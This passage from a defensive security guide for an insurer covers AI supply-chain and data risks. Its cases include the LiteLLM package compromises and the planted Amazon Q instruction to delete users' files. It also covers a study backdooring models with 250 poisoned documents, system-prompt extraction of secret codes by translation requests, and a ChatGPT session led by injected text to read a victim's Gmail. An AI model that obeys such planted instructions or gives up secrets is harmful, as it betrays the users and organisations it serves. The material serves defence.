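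A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. The scanner flagged serious problems in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but the rate didn't fall steadily as popularity increased between those two groups.

### Why coding assistants are a special risk

A coding assistant writes and changes software, usually on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer at the insurer asks one to try a free library for reading invoices. The assistant downloads the library's repository and reads its instructions, which a stranger wrote. It then runs the installation and test commands, which can start any program. The developer's computer also holds their cloud login and perhaps a password for the live claims database.

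An assistant that reads claims emails can misuse only the tools it has, but a coding assistant with an unrestricted command line can do nearly everything the developer can, including sending files to a stranger. It can also expose passwords without an attacker, as in NordLayer's account of the leaked settings file.

Assistants are also getting more tools that can make changes. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 published tools, which found that the share of tool usage involving tools that make changes rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In some companies, assistants can already propose code changes and query internal databases, according to a Cisco study covered in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*.

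In July 2025, an outsider got instructions into the code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, which developers had good reason to trust. The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon released them in an update to its extension for a popular code editor. Amazon withdrew the update and said that no customer resources had been affected.

In August, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software. The packages stole credentials from developers' computers and posted them in public GitHub repositories. They also tried to use any AI coding assistant on the computer to find files worth stealing. A filter that checks the documents an assistant reads would have missed this, because the malicious program prompted the assistant directly. A security team could look for an assistant that starts while a package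 is installing, or for a new public repository in a developer's account.

One confirmed case from 2026 is a vulnerability in an MCP server made by Anthropic, which created the protocol. The server lets an assistant use Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the server's tool for marking files to include in the next recorded change did not check whether a file was inside the project. An attacker could use hostile text to tell the assistant to mark a password file from elsewhere on the computer. A second tool, which displays the marked changes, would then return the file's contents to the model.

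A developer who approved both calls would have seen two routine steps. The approval covered only the call, while the server could open any file the developer could. The flaw is registered as CVE-2026-27735. Huang and colleagues demonstrated it with planted credentials. They started their test at the tool calls, so it doesn't measure how often a model would obey the hostile text.

They also tried restricting the server to the files it needed, which stopped the attack without disrupting normal use. The same was true of all 150 vulnerable cases they confirmed in various servers. However, they only counted a case as confirmed if it passed this test, so the result doesn't show how often such restrictions would break a tool.

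The insurer can run its coding assistants in a container that holds one project, dummy data and no credentials for live systems, and that can reach only a short list of websites. This is better protection than asking developers to approve every command, because they will soon approve commands without reading them. Some tests will stop working because they need the real database, and someone will have to update the list whenever a project needs another website.

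### Flaws in the code that assistants write

A coding assistant can also introduce a vulnerability with no attacker involved. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 prompt templates to seven models and found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. They chose prompts that elicit security-sensitive code, such as password storage and memory handling, so the figure does not apply to AI-written code in general. They also had no comparison group of human programmers, and they founded the company whose tool identified the flaws.

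Many of the flaws involve a program that reserves memory for a list of numbers. If each number takes 4 bytes and someone requests 2^30 + 1 of them, the program needs 2^32 + 4 bytes. That total is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the result wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and writes far past the end. The tool can prove that this happens in 32-bit arithmetic, but not that an attacker could request that many numbers. Most current computers also calculate memory sizes with 64 bits.

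In a smaller test with 50 prompts, telling the models to write secure code lowered the rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Asking a model to review its own code worked better, and the models recognised 70 of 89 programs with proven flaws as vulnerable. *SoK*, a review of 149 papers by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), found that generated code can be insecure even when it passes its functional tests. The insurer should have a person review any generated code that handles logins, payments or customers' files.

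### Reviewing a new tool

The insurer can review each new tool with five questions and keep the answers in its inventory.

| Question | What to record | Reason to refuse the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it? | A link from the publisher's own website to this exact package or address | Only the name matches |
| Which version is fixed? | The version number and a fingerprint of its files | The tool downloads newer code when it starts |
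| What can it reach? | The files, accounts and websites it needs | It works only with access to everything |
| What happens when its description changes? | A saved copy of every tool's name, description and inputs | The client accepts changes without asking anyone |
| Who can switch it off? | A named person, a deputy and the steps they take | Nobody at the insurer can cancel its access |

Checking the publisher takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the Postmark imitation. It reveals little about the quality of the code, though. Anthropic's Git server had a flaw even though its publisher was genuine.

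A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Fixing the version protects against malicious updates, such as those that hit Nx and later LiteLLM, but it also blocks security patches. Someone therefore has to check for updates, perhaps weekly, and install urgent patches sooner. The insurer can't fix the version of a server that runs on the publisher's machines, because the publisher can replace the code at any time. For tools that handle claims, the insurer should prefer a server it can run itself.

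To find out what a tool can reach, the team can run it in a container with a dummy password file outside the permitted folder and try to make the tool return that file. The team should also check what the tool sends out. For an email tool, they can send a message to a test account and compare the intended recipients with those in the mail log. This test would have revealed the extra copy in version 1.0.16 if the team had repeated it after the update.

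Whenever the client fetches a server's list of tools, ordinary software can compare it with the saved copy. If the lists differ, the client should block the changed tool until someone has read the new description. If 30 servers each change once a month and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about five hours a month. A change may arrive some time after the publisher makes it, because the July 2026 version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets clients keep a list for a period that the server sets. The comparison also won't detect new code behind an unchanged description.

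The person who can switch off a tool should practise doing so before an emergency. They may need to cancel its token, block its internet address and remove it from every computer. The practice run will also show which work stops without the tool.

### An approved list or case-by-case review

An approved list is fast for staff because the insurer reviews a tool once and everyone can then use it. But a list of names alone would not have blocked the malicious Postmark update. Each entry needs an exact version and a permitted use.

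Case-by-case review considers what each team wants to do, but it is slow. If staff make 40 requests a month and each review takes four hours, reviewing them is a full-time job for one person. When the queue grows, some developers will install tools without asking.

A list also doesn't show which combinations of tools are risky. A tool that searches email may be safe until someone adds another that can write to a public website. The protocol's maintainers write in their post on safety labels that the risk depends on all the tools in a session. Even 20 approved tools make 190 possible pairs, which is too many to review one by one.

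The insurer can reduce that work by assigning its own labels to show which of Willison's three conditions each tool meets. The client can then block any session whose tools together meet all three. The list is enough for most requests, so the security team can reserve individual reviews for sessions that need all three conditions and for any tool that can run commands, delete records or prepare payments.

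## Checking models and software taken from others

The insurer's claims assistant uses connected tools made by others, along with a model that another company trained, a gateway that passes requests to model providers, and several hundred free software packages. Those packages depend on other packages, so the insurer's servers run code by many people its developers have never heard of.

| What the insurer takes | Example | Can it run code when the insurer loads it? |
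|---|---|---|
| Model file | An open model that reads scanned invoices | Yes, in some formats |
| Dataset | Sample letters for testing the assistant | Usually not, unless it comes with a loading script |
| Library | A Python package for calling models | Yes, sometimes whenever Python starts |
| Container image | A ready-made bundle with a model server inside | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Yes, and it also holds the keys to several providers |
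| Hosted model | A model the insurer calls over the internet | No, but the provider receives the text and can change the model |

Most security teams are already suspicious of downloaded programs. They are more likely to overlook model files, which look like data.

### Model files that run code

A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Developers long saved these numbers with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can include calling a Python function. Someone can therefore add a command to a model file that the computer will run while loading the file, before anyone uses the model, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

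Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, removes this possibility. The file starts with an index of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program only has to copy them into memory. PyTorch, the most widely used library for this work, still reads pickle files, but since version 2.6 it blocks any step outside an approved list by default.

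Scanning pickle files for malicious commands gives weaker protection. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that a common scanner had not flagged. The malicious command in each file came first and the rest of the file was broken, so the command ran before loading failed.

Safetensors doesn't cover the extra Python code that some models need from the same download. That code runs only if a developer switches on an option for it, and the insurer should leave that option off unless someone has read the code. The format also can't reveal hidden behaviour that someone trained into the weights.

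If the insurer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, a developer can convert it to safetensors in a container with no credentials or internet access. This usually takes minutes, though some older models contain objects that safetensors can't store.

### Model names that change hands

Software usually downloads a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, a stranger may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Any program that still uses the old names then downloads the stranger's model.

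In September 2025, the research group Unit 42 demonstrated an attack through the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered the abandoned account names, uploaded files containing a command and deployed them from the catalogues. The command gave them access to the environment in which the model ran. They attacked only their own deployments.

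The insurer can avoid the problem by downloading an exact revision of a model, recording the fingerprint of its files and keeping its own copy. The main cost is storage, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Package names that a model invents

Coding assistants sometimes tell a developer to install a package that doesn't exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on hundreds of thousands of coding requests and reported in 2025 that the models had invented at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. Newer models probably invent fewer. When the researchers repeated requests that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore ask common questions, collect the names that recur and register them.

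To test whether people would install a package that AI models had invented, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, registered an empty one called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept recommending. The real command of that name comes from a package with a different name. The empty package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, with some of the downloads probably made by automated systems. Lanyado also found the name in the installation instructions of a research project at Alibaba. An attacker who had registered the name could have stolen the credentials on each computer that installed the package.

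Checking that a package exists does not help once an attacker has registered its name. The insurer can instead restrict its coding assistants to installing from an internal store of approved packages. Developers will have to wait for approval when they need a new package.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM

Even a developer who checked LiteLLM's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong, because LiteLLM is a genuine product of the company BerriAI. The attack began with a different program, a free security scanner called Trivy.

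SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow and stole one of Trivy's access tokens. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and an intruder may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on for GitHub's automated builds, so projects set to use an older, trusted version got malicious code too.

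BerriAI used Trivy to scan LiteLLM but had not pinned it to a specific version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise started with Trivy, which is plausible but unproven. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of BerriAI's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and every one showed a clean version of Trivy. Boost Security thinks a developer's computer or another job may have fetched the tainted version.

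The scanning job could reach more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. A scanner needs access to a project's code, but not to the password for publishing it. If BerriAI had kept that password out of the scanning job, a tainted scanner running there could not have stolen it.

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. BerriAI and Boost Security both say the attacker bypassed BerriAI's build process, and the missing release labels on GitHub support their account. SOCRadar also cites a conflicting account, in which the build process published the tainted packages.

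The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python executes every time it starts. Once that version was installed, any Python program on the computer could trigger the theft, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other computers, and environment variables, where developers often keep model keys. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then installed a second program that regularly checked for new commands. If it found a usable credential for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers, it tried to spread to the cluster's other machines.

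Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon found the malicious code after a mistake in it made his computer run out of memory. The code started a new Python process, which triggered the startup file again and started another process, in a repeating cycle. Without that mistake, the theft might have continued for much longer.

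The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. At 12:49 they used it to close the public warning about the package, where 293 of the 334 comments were generic messages such as "Thanks for the tip!". They then made 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes. A customer who relied on the warning page could have concluded that the problem was solved, so the insurer should follow at least one source that the software's maker doesn't control.

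### Why thieves want a gateway

A gateway holds the keys to every provider behind it, so an attacker who breaks into that one program gets them all. The gateway's settings probably also contain the password for the database where it keeps its records.

LiteLLM is also present at companies that never chose it. SOCRadar lists several AI frameworks that install it automatically, including CrewAI, MLflow and DSPy. The insurer's developers might have added one of these to build a small agent and installed LiteLLM along with it.

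### Forty minutes, five hours or five days

Reports disagree on how long the March attack lasted because they measure different things. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes after the first upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that PyPI and BerriAI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload. BerriAI asks customers to check everything they installed up to 16:00. The insurer should use this longer window, because copies can remain in a local cache after PyPI blocks a version.

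SOCRadar's five-day figure covers the wider campaign. Its earliest record of stolen data is from 19 March at 18:05, shortly after the compromised version of Trivy appeared, and its last is from the evening of 24 March.

The figures for organisations have the same problem, and it helps to separate three stages.

| Stage | What it means | Evidence from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A computer downloaded a tainted version of LiteLLM | Probably well under 94,000 downloads |
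| Exposure | Malicious code from the campaign ran where it could read credentials | Captured files that SOCRadar links to 2,188 organisations |
| Confirmed theft | The victim or an investigator confirms that someone broke in or took data | Mercor, and a few cases from the wider campaign |

SOCRadar puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, or about 94,000 in 40 minutes, which is fewer than the hundreds of thousands of automated installs it claims for that period. Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions, and a single build machine can download the same package dozens of times a day.

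The widely reported figure of more than 2,500 organisations comes from files that the attackers collected from build systems. SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) first appear before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack. The malicious LiteLLM packages didn't exist yet, so they can't have caused those first exposures. Only 103 first appear on the day of the attack, but some of the others may also have installed the packages.

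It is also hard to judge the damage from a captured file. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 build runs and no secrets. SOCRadar warns that its figures are not a count of victims, but others often repeat them without that warning. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the attack as "impacting over 2,500 organizations" and changes SOCRadar's 434,000 captured files to 434,000 software pipelines.

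### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a start-up that uses AI to recruit staff, was the first company to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM compromise had led to a breach of its systems. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for the company's private network. If so, replacing only the model keys would not have kept them out.

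The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The interviews show job applicants' faces and voices, which can't be replaced like a stolen passport. Mercor confirmed the breach, but the amounts are the group's own claims.

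Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. It had no obvious way to count the others, and being one of many victims makes a company look less careless.

According to SOCRadar, the EU's security team concluded with high confidence that attackers also got into a European Commission cloud account through the campaign's Trivy stage and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar also reports that Sophos, a security company, confirmed at least one ransomware attack using credentials from the campaign.

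### Signed malware in October

On 21 October, LiteLLM customers received malware again. LiteLLM admits that this time its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

BerriAI had tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company released from a private repository, signed its container images and normally allowed publishing only from an account tied to one office laptop. That week it had temporarily given release rights to more people so that two engineers could send out daily fixes.

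*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, had put in a public repository in May. BerriAI noticed the mistake and removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October the attacker used the key to get into an internal tool and obtained three engineers' GitHub tokens.

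According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one of the three accounts to change and start the release process, the second to approve the release, and the third to delete the records. Requiring two people to approve a release offers no protection when one attacker controls both accounts.

The package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and Martin cites the security company Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image had been safe in March, but in October the tainted image was available for more than two and a half hours under labels such as "latest", and anyone who used that label to download the image received the tainted version.

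### Fixing versions and checking where they came from

The insurer's developers should pin every package to an exact version, including packages that other packages install. If they pin only CrewAI, for example, the version of LiteLLM installed with it could still change. They should also record a fingerprint of each package's files, because the attackers on 19 March changed what existing version labels pointed to. Container images and the scanners that check the insurer's code need the same treatment. These measures would have kept both tainted LiteLLM releases from reaching the insurer unless someone had approved them.

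A signature proves that a file came from whoever controlled the signing process. Checking it shows whether anyone altered the file after signing, but could not reveal the October malware, because the attacker had taken over the signing process. Signatures are still worth checking, because the checks take little effort once a developer has set them up.

Comparing a package with its public source code would have revealed both attacks. The March versions had no matching release on GitHub, and the source code labelled 1.107.0 there was clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) focuses mainly on such mismatches. The comparison is harder for compiled software, because the published file looks nothing like the source, so the insurer may have to limit this check to gateways and other programs that hold many credentials.

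### What a delay costs

The insurer can also wait before installing new releases. Even a one-day delay would have prevented both LiteLLM infections, since PyPI removed the packages within two hours. A delay doesn't help against malicious code that stays hidden longer. It also works partly because other people install new versions first. McMahon, for example, found the March code because it crashed his computer.

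Updating quickly to the next version after an attack can also be risky. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* describes how Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, replaced two tainted versions of its library with a clean one in December 2024. Users then reported two more tainted versions.

But delaying updates also delays security fixes. After the March attack, version 1.82.6 was the last release known to be free of the malicious code, and a cautious company might have stayed on it for months. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists several vulnerabilities that BerriAI fixed only in 1.83.0. One was critical but affected only gateways with a particular login option switched on. Another flaw, in the code that checks customers' keys, affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6.

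Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. LiteLLM warns that a public patch can give attackers who use AI agents "an immediate blueprint" before customers have upgraded, so it plans to distribute the most urgent fixes privately first.

The insurer could reasonably wait three days before installing ordinary updates and review security fixes on the day they appear. For each fix, someone checks that the maker has published a description of the flaw, that the insurer's settings expose it to the flaw and that the new package matches its source. Skipping this review would defeat the purpose of the delay, because an attacker can label malware as an urgent fix. Six two-hour reviews a month would take 12 hours of a developer's time. If a gateway can't be updated that day, the team can block access to it from the internet until it is.

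### Listing components and replacing credentials

When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python library in May 2026, LiteLLM could tell its customers that its software didn't use the library. The insurer needs a component list to answer such questions just as quickly. For each package, the list records the exact version, the fingerprint and every system that runs it, including build machines and developers' laptops. For each model, it also records the source account, the revision, the file format and any extra code. Software can generate most of the package list, but someone may have to enter the models by hand.

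The list has to include past versions. A build machine might have installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:00 on 24 March and deleted everything at 11:10. A search of that machine the next day would find nothing, but the build log would still show the installation.

If a tainted version has run, attackers can still use any credentials it stole after it is removed. Datadog advises replacing every credential that the affected program could reach, including any it could fetch from a central password store. The insurer should start with those that can publish code, change build systems or open other secrets. At 15 minutes each, replacing the 230 secrets that BerriAI's scanning job could reach would take about 58 hours, compared with 45 minutes for a job that can reach only three.

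The team should create the new credentials from a clean computer and cancel the old ones at the same time. Otherwise an intruder who still has access may copy the replacements, as may have happened at Aqua Security. Deleting the file that contained a key doesn't cancel it, so the team should try each old key afterwards to confirm that the service rejects it.

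## Protecting training data, document stores and agent memory

A genuine model from a trustworthy publisher can still mislead the insurer's clerks if someone has altered the text it learns from or looks up, and it can reveal private text to people who have no right to see it. To prevent these problems, the insurer has to control who can add text to its systems and who can get text out.

| Target | Danger | Example at the insurer | Where it has happened |
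|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Changes behaviour | A hidden phrase makes the model misjudge a claim | Laboratory experiments |
| Document store | Changes behaviour | A false guideline alters answers about burst pipes | Laboratory experiments and researchers' tests of real products |
| Agent memory | Changes behaviour | The assistant keeps recommending one repair firm | Attempts by real companies, with unknown effect |
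| System prompt | Gives data away | A fraudster reads the rules for approving claims | Real products |
| Text a model has memorised | Gives data away | A model repeats a customer's letter | Researchers' tests of real models |
| Stored vectors | Gives data away | A thief works out a claimant's illness | Laboratory experiments |
| Separation between customers | Gives data away | A stranger's session obtains a clerk's email | A researchers' test of ChatGPT, and accidental leaks |

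### A trigger planted with 250 documents

Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could write pages that train a model to behave normally until a chosen phrase, called a trigger, appears in its input. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally trained the larger ones on more text. They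 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

They then gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

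The study did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial product. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model approve one firm's invoices might need more documents.

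Another of the team's experiments is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further on its own examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. So if the insurer fine-tuned a model on old claims letters, it couldn't count on thousands of genuine letters to dilute a few hundred planted ones. It would need to know where each letter came from and review any examples from outside contractors before adding them.

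The insurer can't inspect the training text of a model it buys. Its best protection against a backdoor introduced through that text is to set fixed limits on what the model's output can cause, which is also its best protection against prompt injection.

### False documents in a searchable archive

Poisoning a document store takes much less effort than poisoning training data, because one document may be enough and the attacker doesn't have to influence training. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 study, made the attack widely known. The planted text has to rank high enough in the search to reach the model, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The email in EchoLeak met the first requirement by covering many topics that staff ask about.

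EchoLeak also relied on hidden instructions, but a poisoned document can work without them. It might state that burst-pipe repairs under £5,000 need no inspection. A prompt-injection filter has nothing to detect, and a model that repeats the statement is working as designed.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting which sources a search may use, labelling documents with their origin, filtering the results and checking that documents are current. Checking that documents are current also helps when there is no attacker. If the real inspection limit changed in January and the archive still holds the old guideline, clerks may get the wrong limit, just as they would from a forgery.

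### Memories planted by marketing departments

Legitimate businesses are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses, including one that sells security products. A free software package supplies the code for such a button, so a marketing department needs little skill to add one.

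These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored the planted memory or changed a recommendation because of it, and says the effect varied by assistant and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The review covered only links sent by email, so it is weak evidence of how many buttons exist on the web.

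At the insurer, a clerk might click such a button on a repair firm's website while checking its opening hours. Months later, the assistant might put that firm first when she asks for a plumber, and she would have no reason to connect that recommendation with the click. If the assistant treats the firm's whole website as reliable, it may also rely on comments strangers have left there.

The security team can search email, chat and web logs for links that open an assistant with a prefilled request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, so the team still has to check that person's saved memories. Some assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, let users view and delete them.

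Memory can also leak data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could have let an attacker steal private information from the memories ChatGPT stores about its users.

### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put a database password or the rules for approving refunds in the system prompt and tell the model to keep them secret.

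In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how well 363 models follow an order to keep a secret. Their project, Nevan, used models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They put a random 16-character code into each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code by talking to the model as an ordinary user.

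The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 86% of those that could be tested. Another 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. The agent first asked for a translation of the instructions into French, which was enough for 116 models. It used other methods only on models that had resisted, so these results don't show that French is the best method.

Fifty models never revealed the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The agent had roughly 2,700 further conversations with the most resistant models, and only one of them revealed the code. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 revealed the code and the earlier GPT-5 did not.

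A model might be less likely to reveal a bank password than this meaningless code. But Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies of the code, so they would have missed a model that revealed half of it. One success also doesn't show how often the same request would work.

Strangers have also extracted system prompts from real products. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of these prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. They also cite a 2025 study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, which found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

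A leaked prompt that only asks for polite answers does little harm. But if the insurer's prompt tells the assistant to accept claims under £1,000 without photographs, a fraudster who reads it will claim £990. Moving the rule into ordinary software hides it, but he could still discover the threshold by submitting a few claims. The insurer would also need to check a random share of small claims, which takes staff time and delays some honest customers.

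### Text recovered from models and vectors

A model can memorise parts of its training text and later repeat them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that this is most likely for text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented in the training data. An attacker can also use membership inference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. That could itself be revealing if the model was trained only on fraud cases. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct typical inputs or sensitive facts about the people in the data.

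The text that researchers have extracted from commercial models came from the developers' training data. Sending questions to such a model does not put a company's data into the model's weights unless the company's contract lets the provider train on what it sends.

A model fine-tuned on customer files may reveal their content to users who aren't allowed to read them. Fine-tuning mixes the content into the model's weights, and the model can't apply each file's access rights as a document store can. Removing one customer's data may also require retraining the model. The insurer should therefore keep customer files in a searchable store and fine-tune only on text that every user of the model may read.

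Software that searches a document store by meaning converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. These vectors can reveal what the passages say, but they look anonymous, so a developer may copy them to a less protected server. A thief who has the vectors and access to the same conversion software can convert guesses, such as "the claimant has epilepsy" and "the claimant has asthma", and see which is closer to a stored vector. Researchers have also trained models that turn vectors back into approximate text.

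The insurer should give vectors the same protection as the documents they came from. When it deletes a customer's letter, it has to delete the vectors too, including those in backups and test copies.

### When one customer's session reaches another's

Companies that rent an AI service share its computers with other customers and rely on the supplier to keep each customer separate. In September 2026, the security company Check Point showed that this separation had failed in ChatGPT.

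ChatGPT runs code in a container that can't connect to the internet or to other users' containers. When a task needed extra software packages, the container fetched them from an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could also attach text to items in that service, and that other accounts' containers could read it. Check Point could therefore leave a message from one account and collect it from another, splitting longer messages into pieces.

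This alone did not expose anyone's email, because the victim's session also needed an instruction to look for messages there. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the instruction could arrive in text that the victim pasted, in a shared conversation or in a custom version of ChatGPT. After that, when the victim asked a single ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result for the attacker.

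A victim might have noticed a small label showing that ChatGPT had connected to Gmail, but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that it appeared only after the mail had been read. OpenAI has shut down the internal service involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The attack was a demonstration, and there are no publicly known victims.

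It was also Check Point's second such finding in a few months. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden route from ChatGPT's containers to the public internet. Both cases depended on a service that the designers had not treated as a way to send data.

A bug can expose one customer's data to another without any attack. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

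The insurer can't inspect a supplier's internal services, but it can ask the supplier which ones different customers' sessions share and whether a session can write to them. It can also disconnect mailboxes that staff don't need and require approval before ChatGPT uses a connected app. If a clerk asks about holiday rules and sees a request to read her email, she can then refuse. Requiring approval adds a click to every legitimate use, so it suits connections that staff use rarely.

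A company that runs its own AI platform is itself responsible for keeping customers' data separate. Dify, an open-source platform, released version 1.14.2 to fix flaws that could expose one customer's chats and files to another, according to Check Point Research.

### How a false guideline spreads

Suppose the insurer lets repair firms upload invoices to a shared claims folder. A dishonest firm uploads a two-page document that looks like internal guidance and says that burst-pipe repairs under £5,000 need no inspection, when the real limit is £1,000. Overnight, the indexing software splits the document into passages, converts them into vectors and adds them to the archive.

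The next morning, a clerk asks the assistant whether a £3,400 repair needs an inspection. The search finds both guidelines, but the false one closely matches the wording of the question and ranks first. The assistant says no inspection is needed and records this in the ticket.

Ticket notes also go into the archive, so the false rule now appears there in a note written by the insurer's own assistant. That note looks more trustworthy than an upload from a repair firm. Another clerk, tired of asking, tells her assistant to remember the £5,000 limit.

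Three weeks later, a manager notices that nobody has inspected that firm's work all month. By then, 60 answers have used the false document, and 45 of them have led to ticket notes. Another 18 answers have used only those notes. If the team deletes only the document, the notes and the saved memory will keep the rule in use.

To trace the rule, the team starts with one wrong answer. The log lists the passages that the search supplied for that answer, and each passage has an identifier that leads to the document, its upload date and the repair firm's account. The team then finds every answer that used a passage from the document, every note and memory that came from those answers, and every answer that used those notes or memories. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing new.

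This gives the team 78 answers to check and a list of claims to reopen. The team corrects the notes, erases the memory and uses the indexing software to rebuild the affected vectors. It should also check the firm's other uploads, which may include more planted documents.

If the log had recorded only questions and answers, the team would have had to search for "£5,000" and would have missed every answer that just said "no inspection needed". Recording the identifiers of the retrieved passages takes little storage. Even if each of the 200,000 items the assistant processes in a day led to a search with ten results, the identifiers would take up about 32 megabytes at 16 bytes each.

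### Preparing the stores

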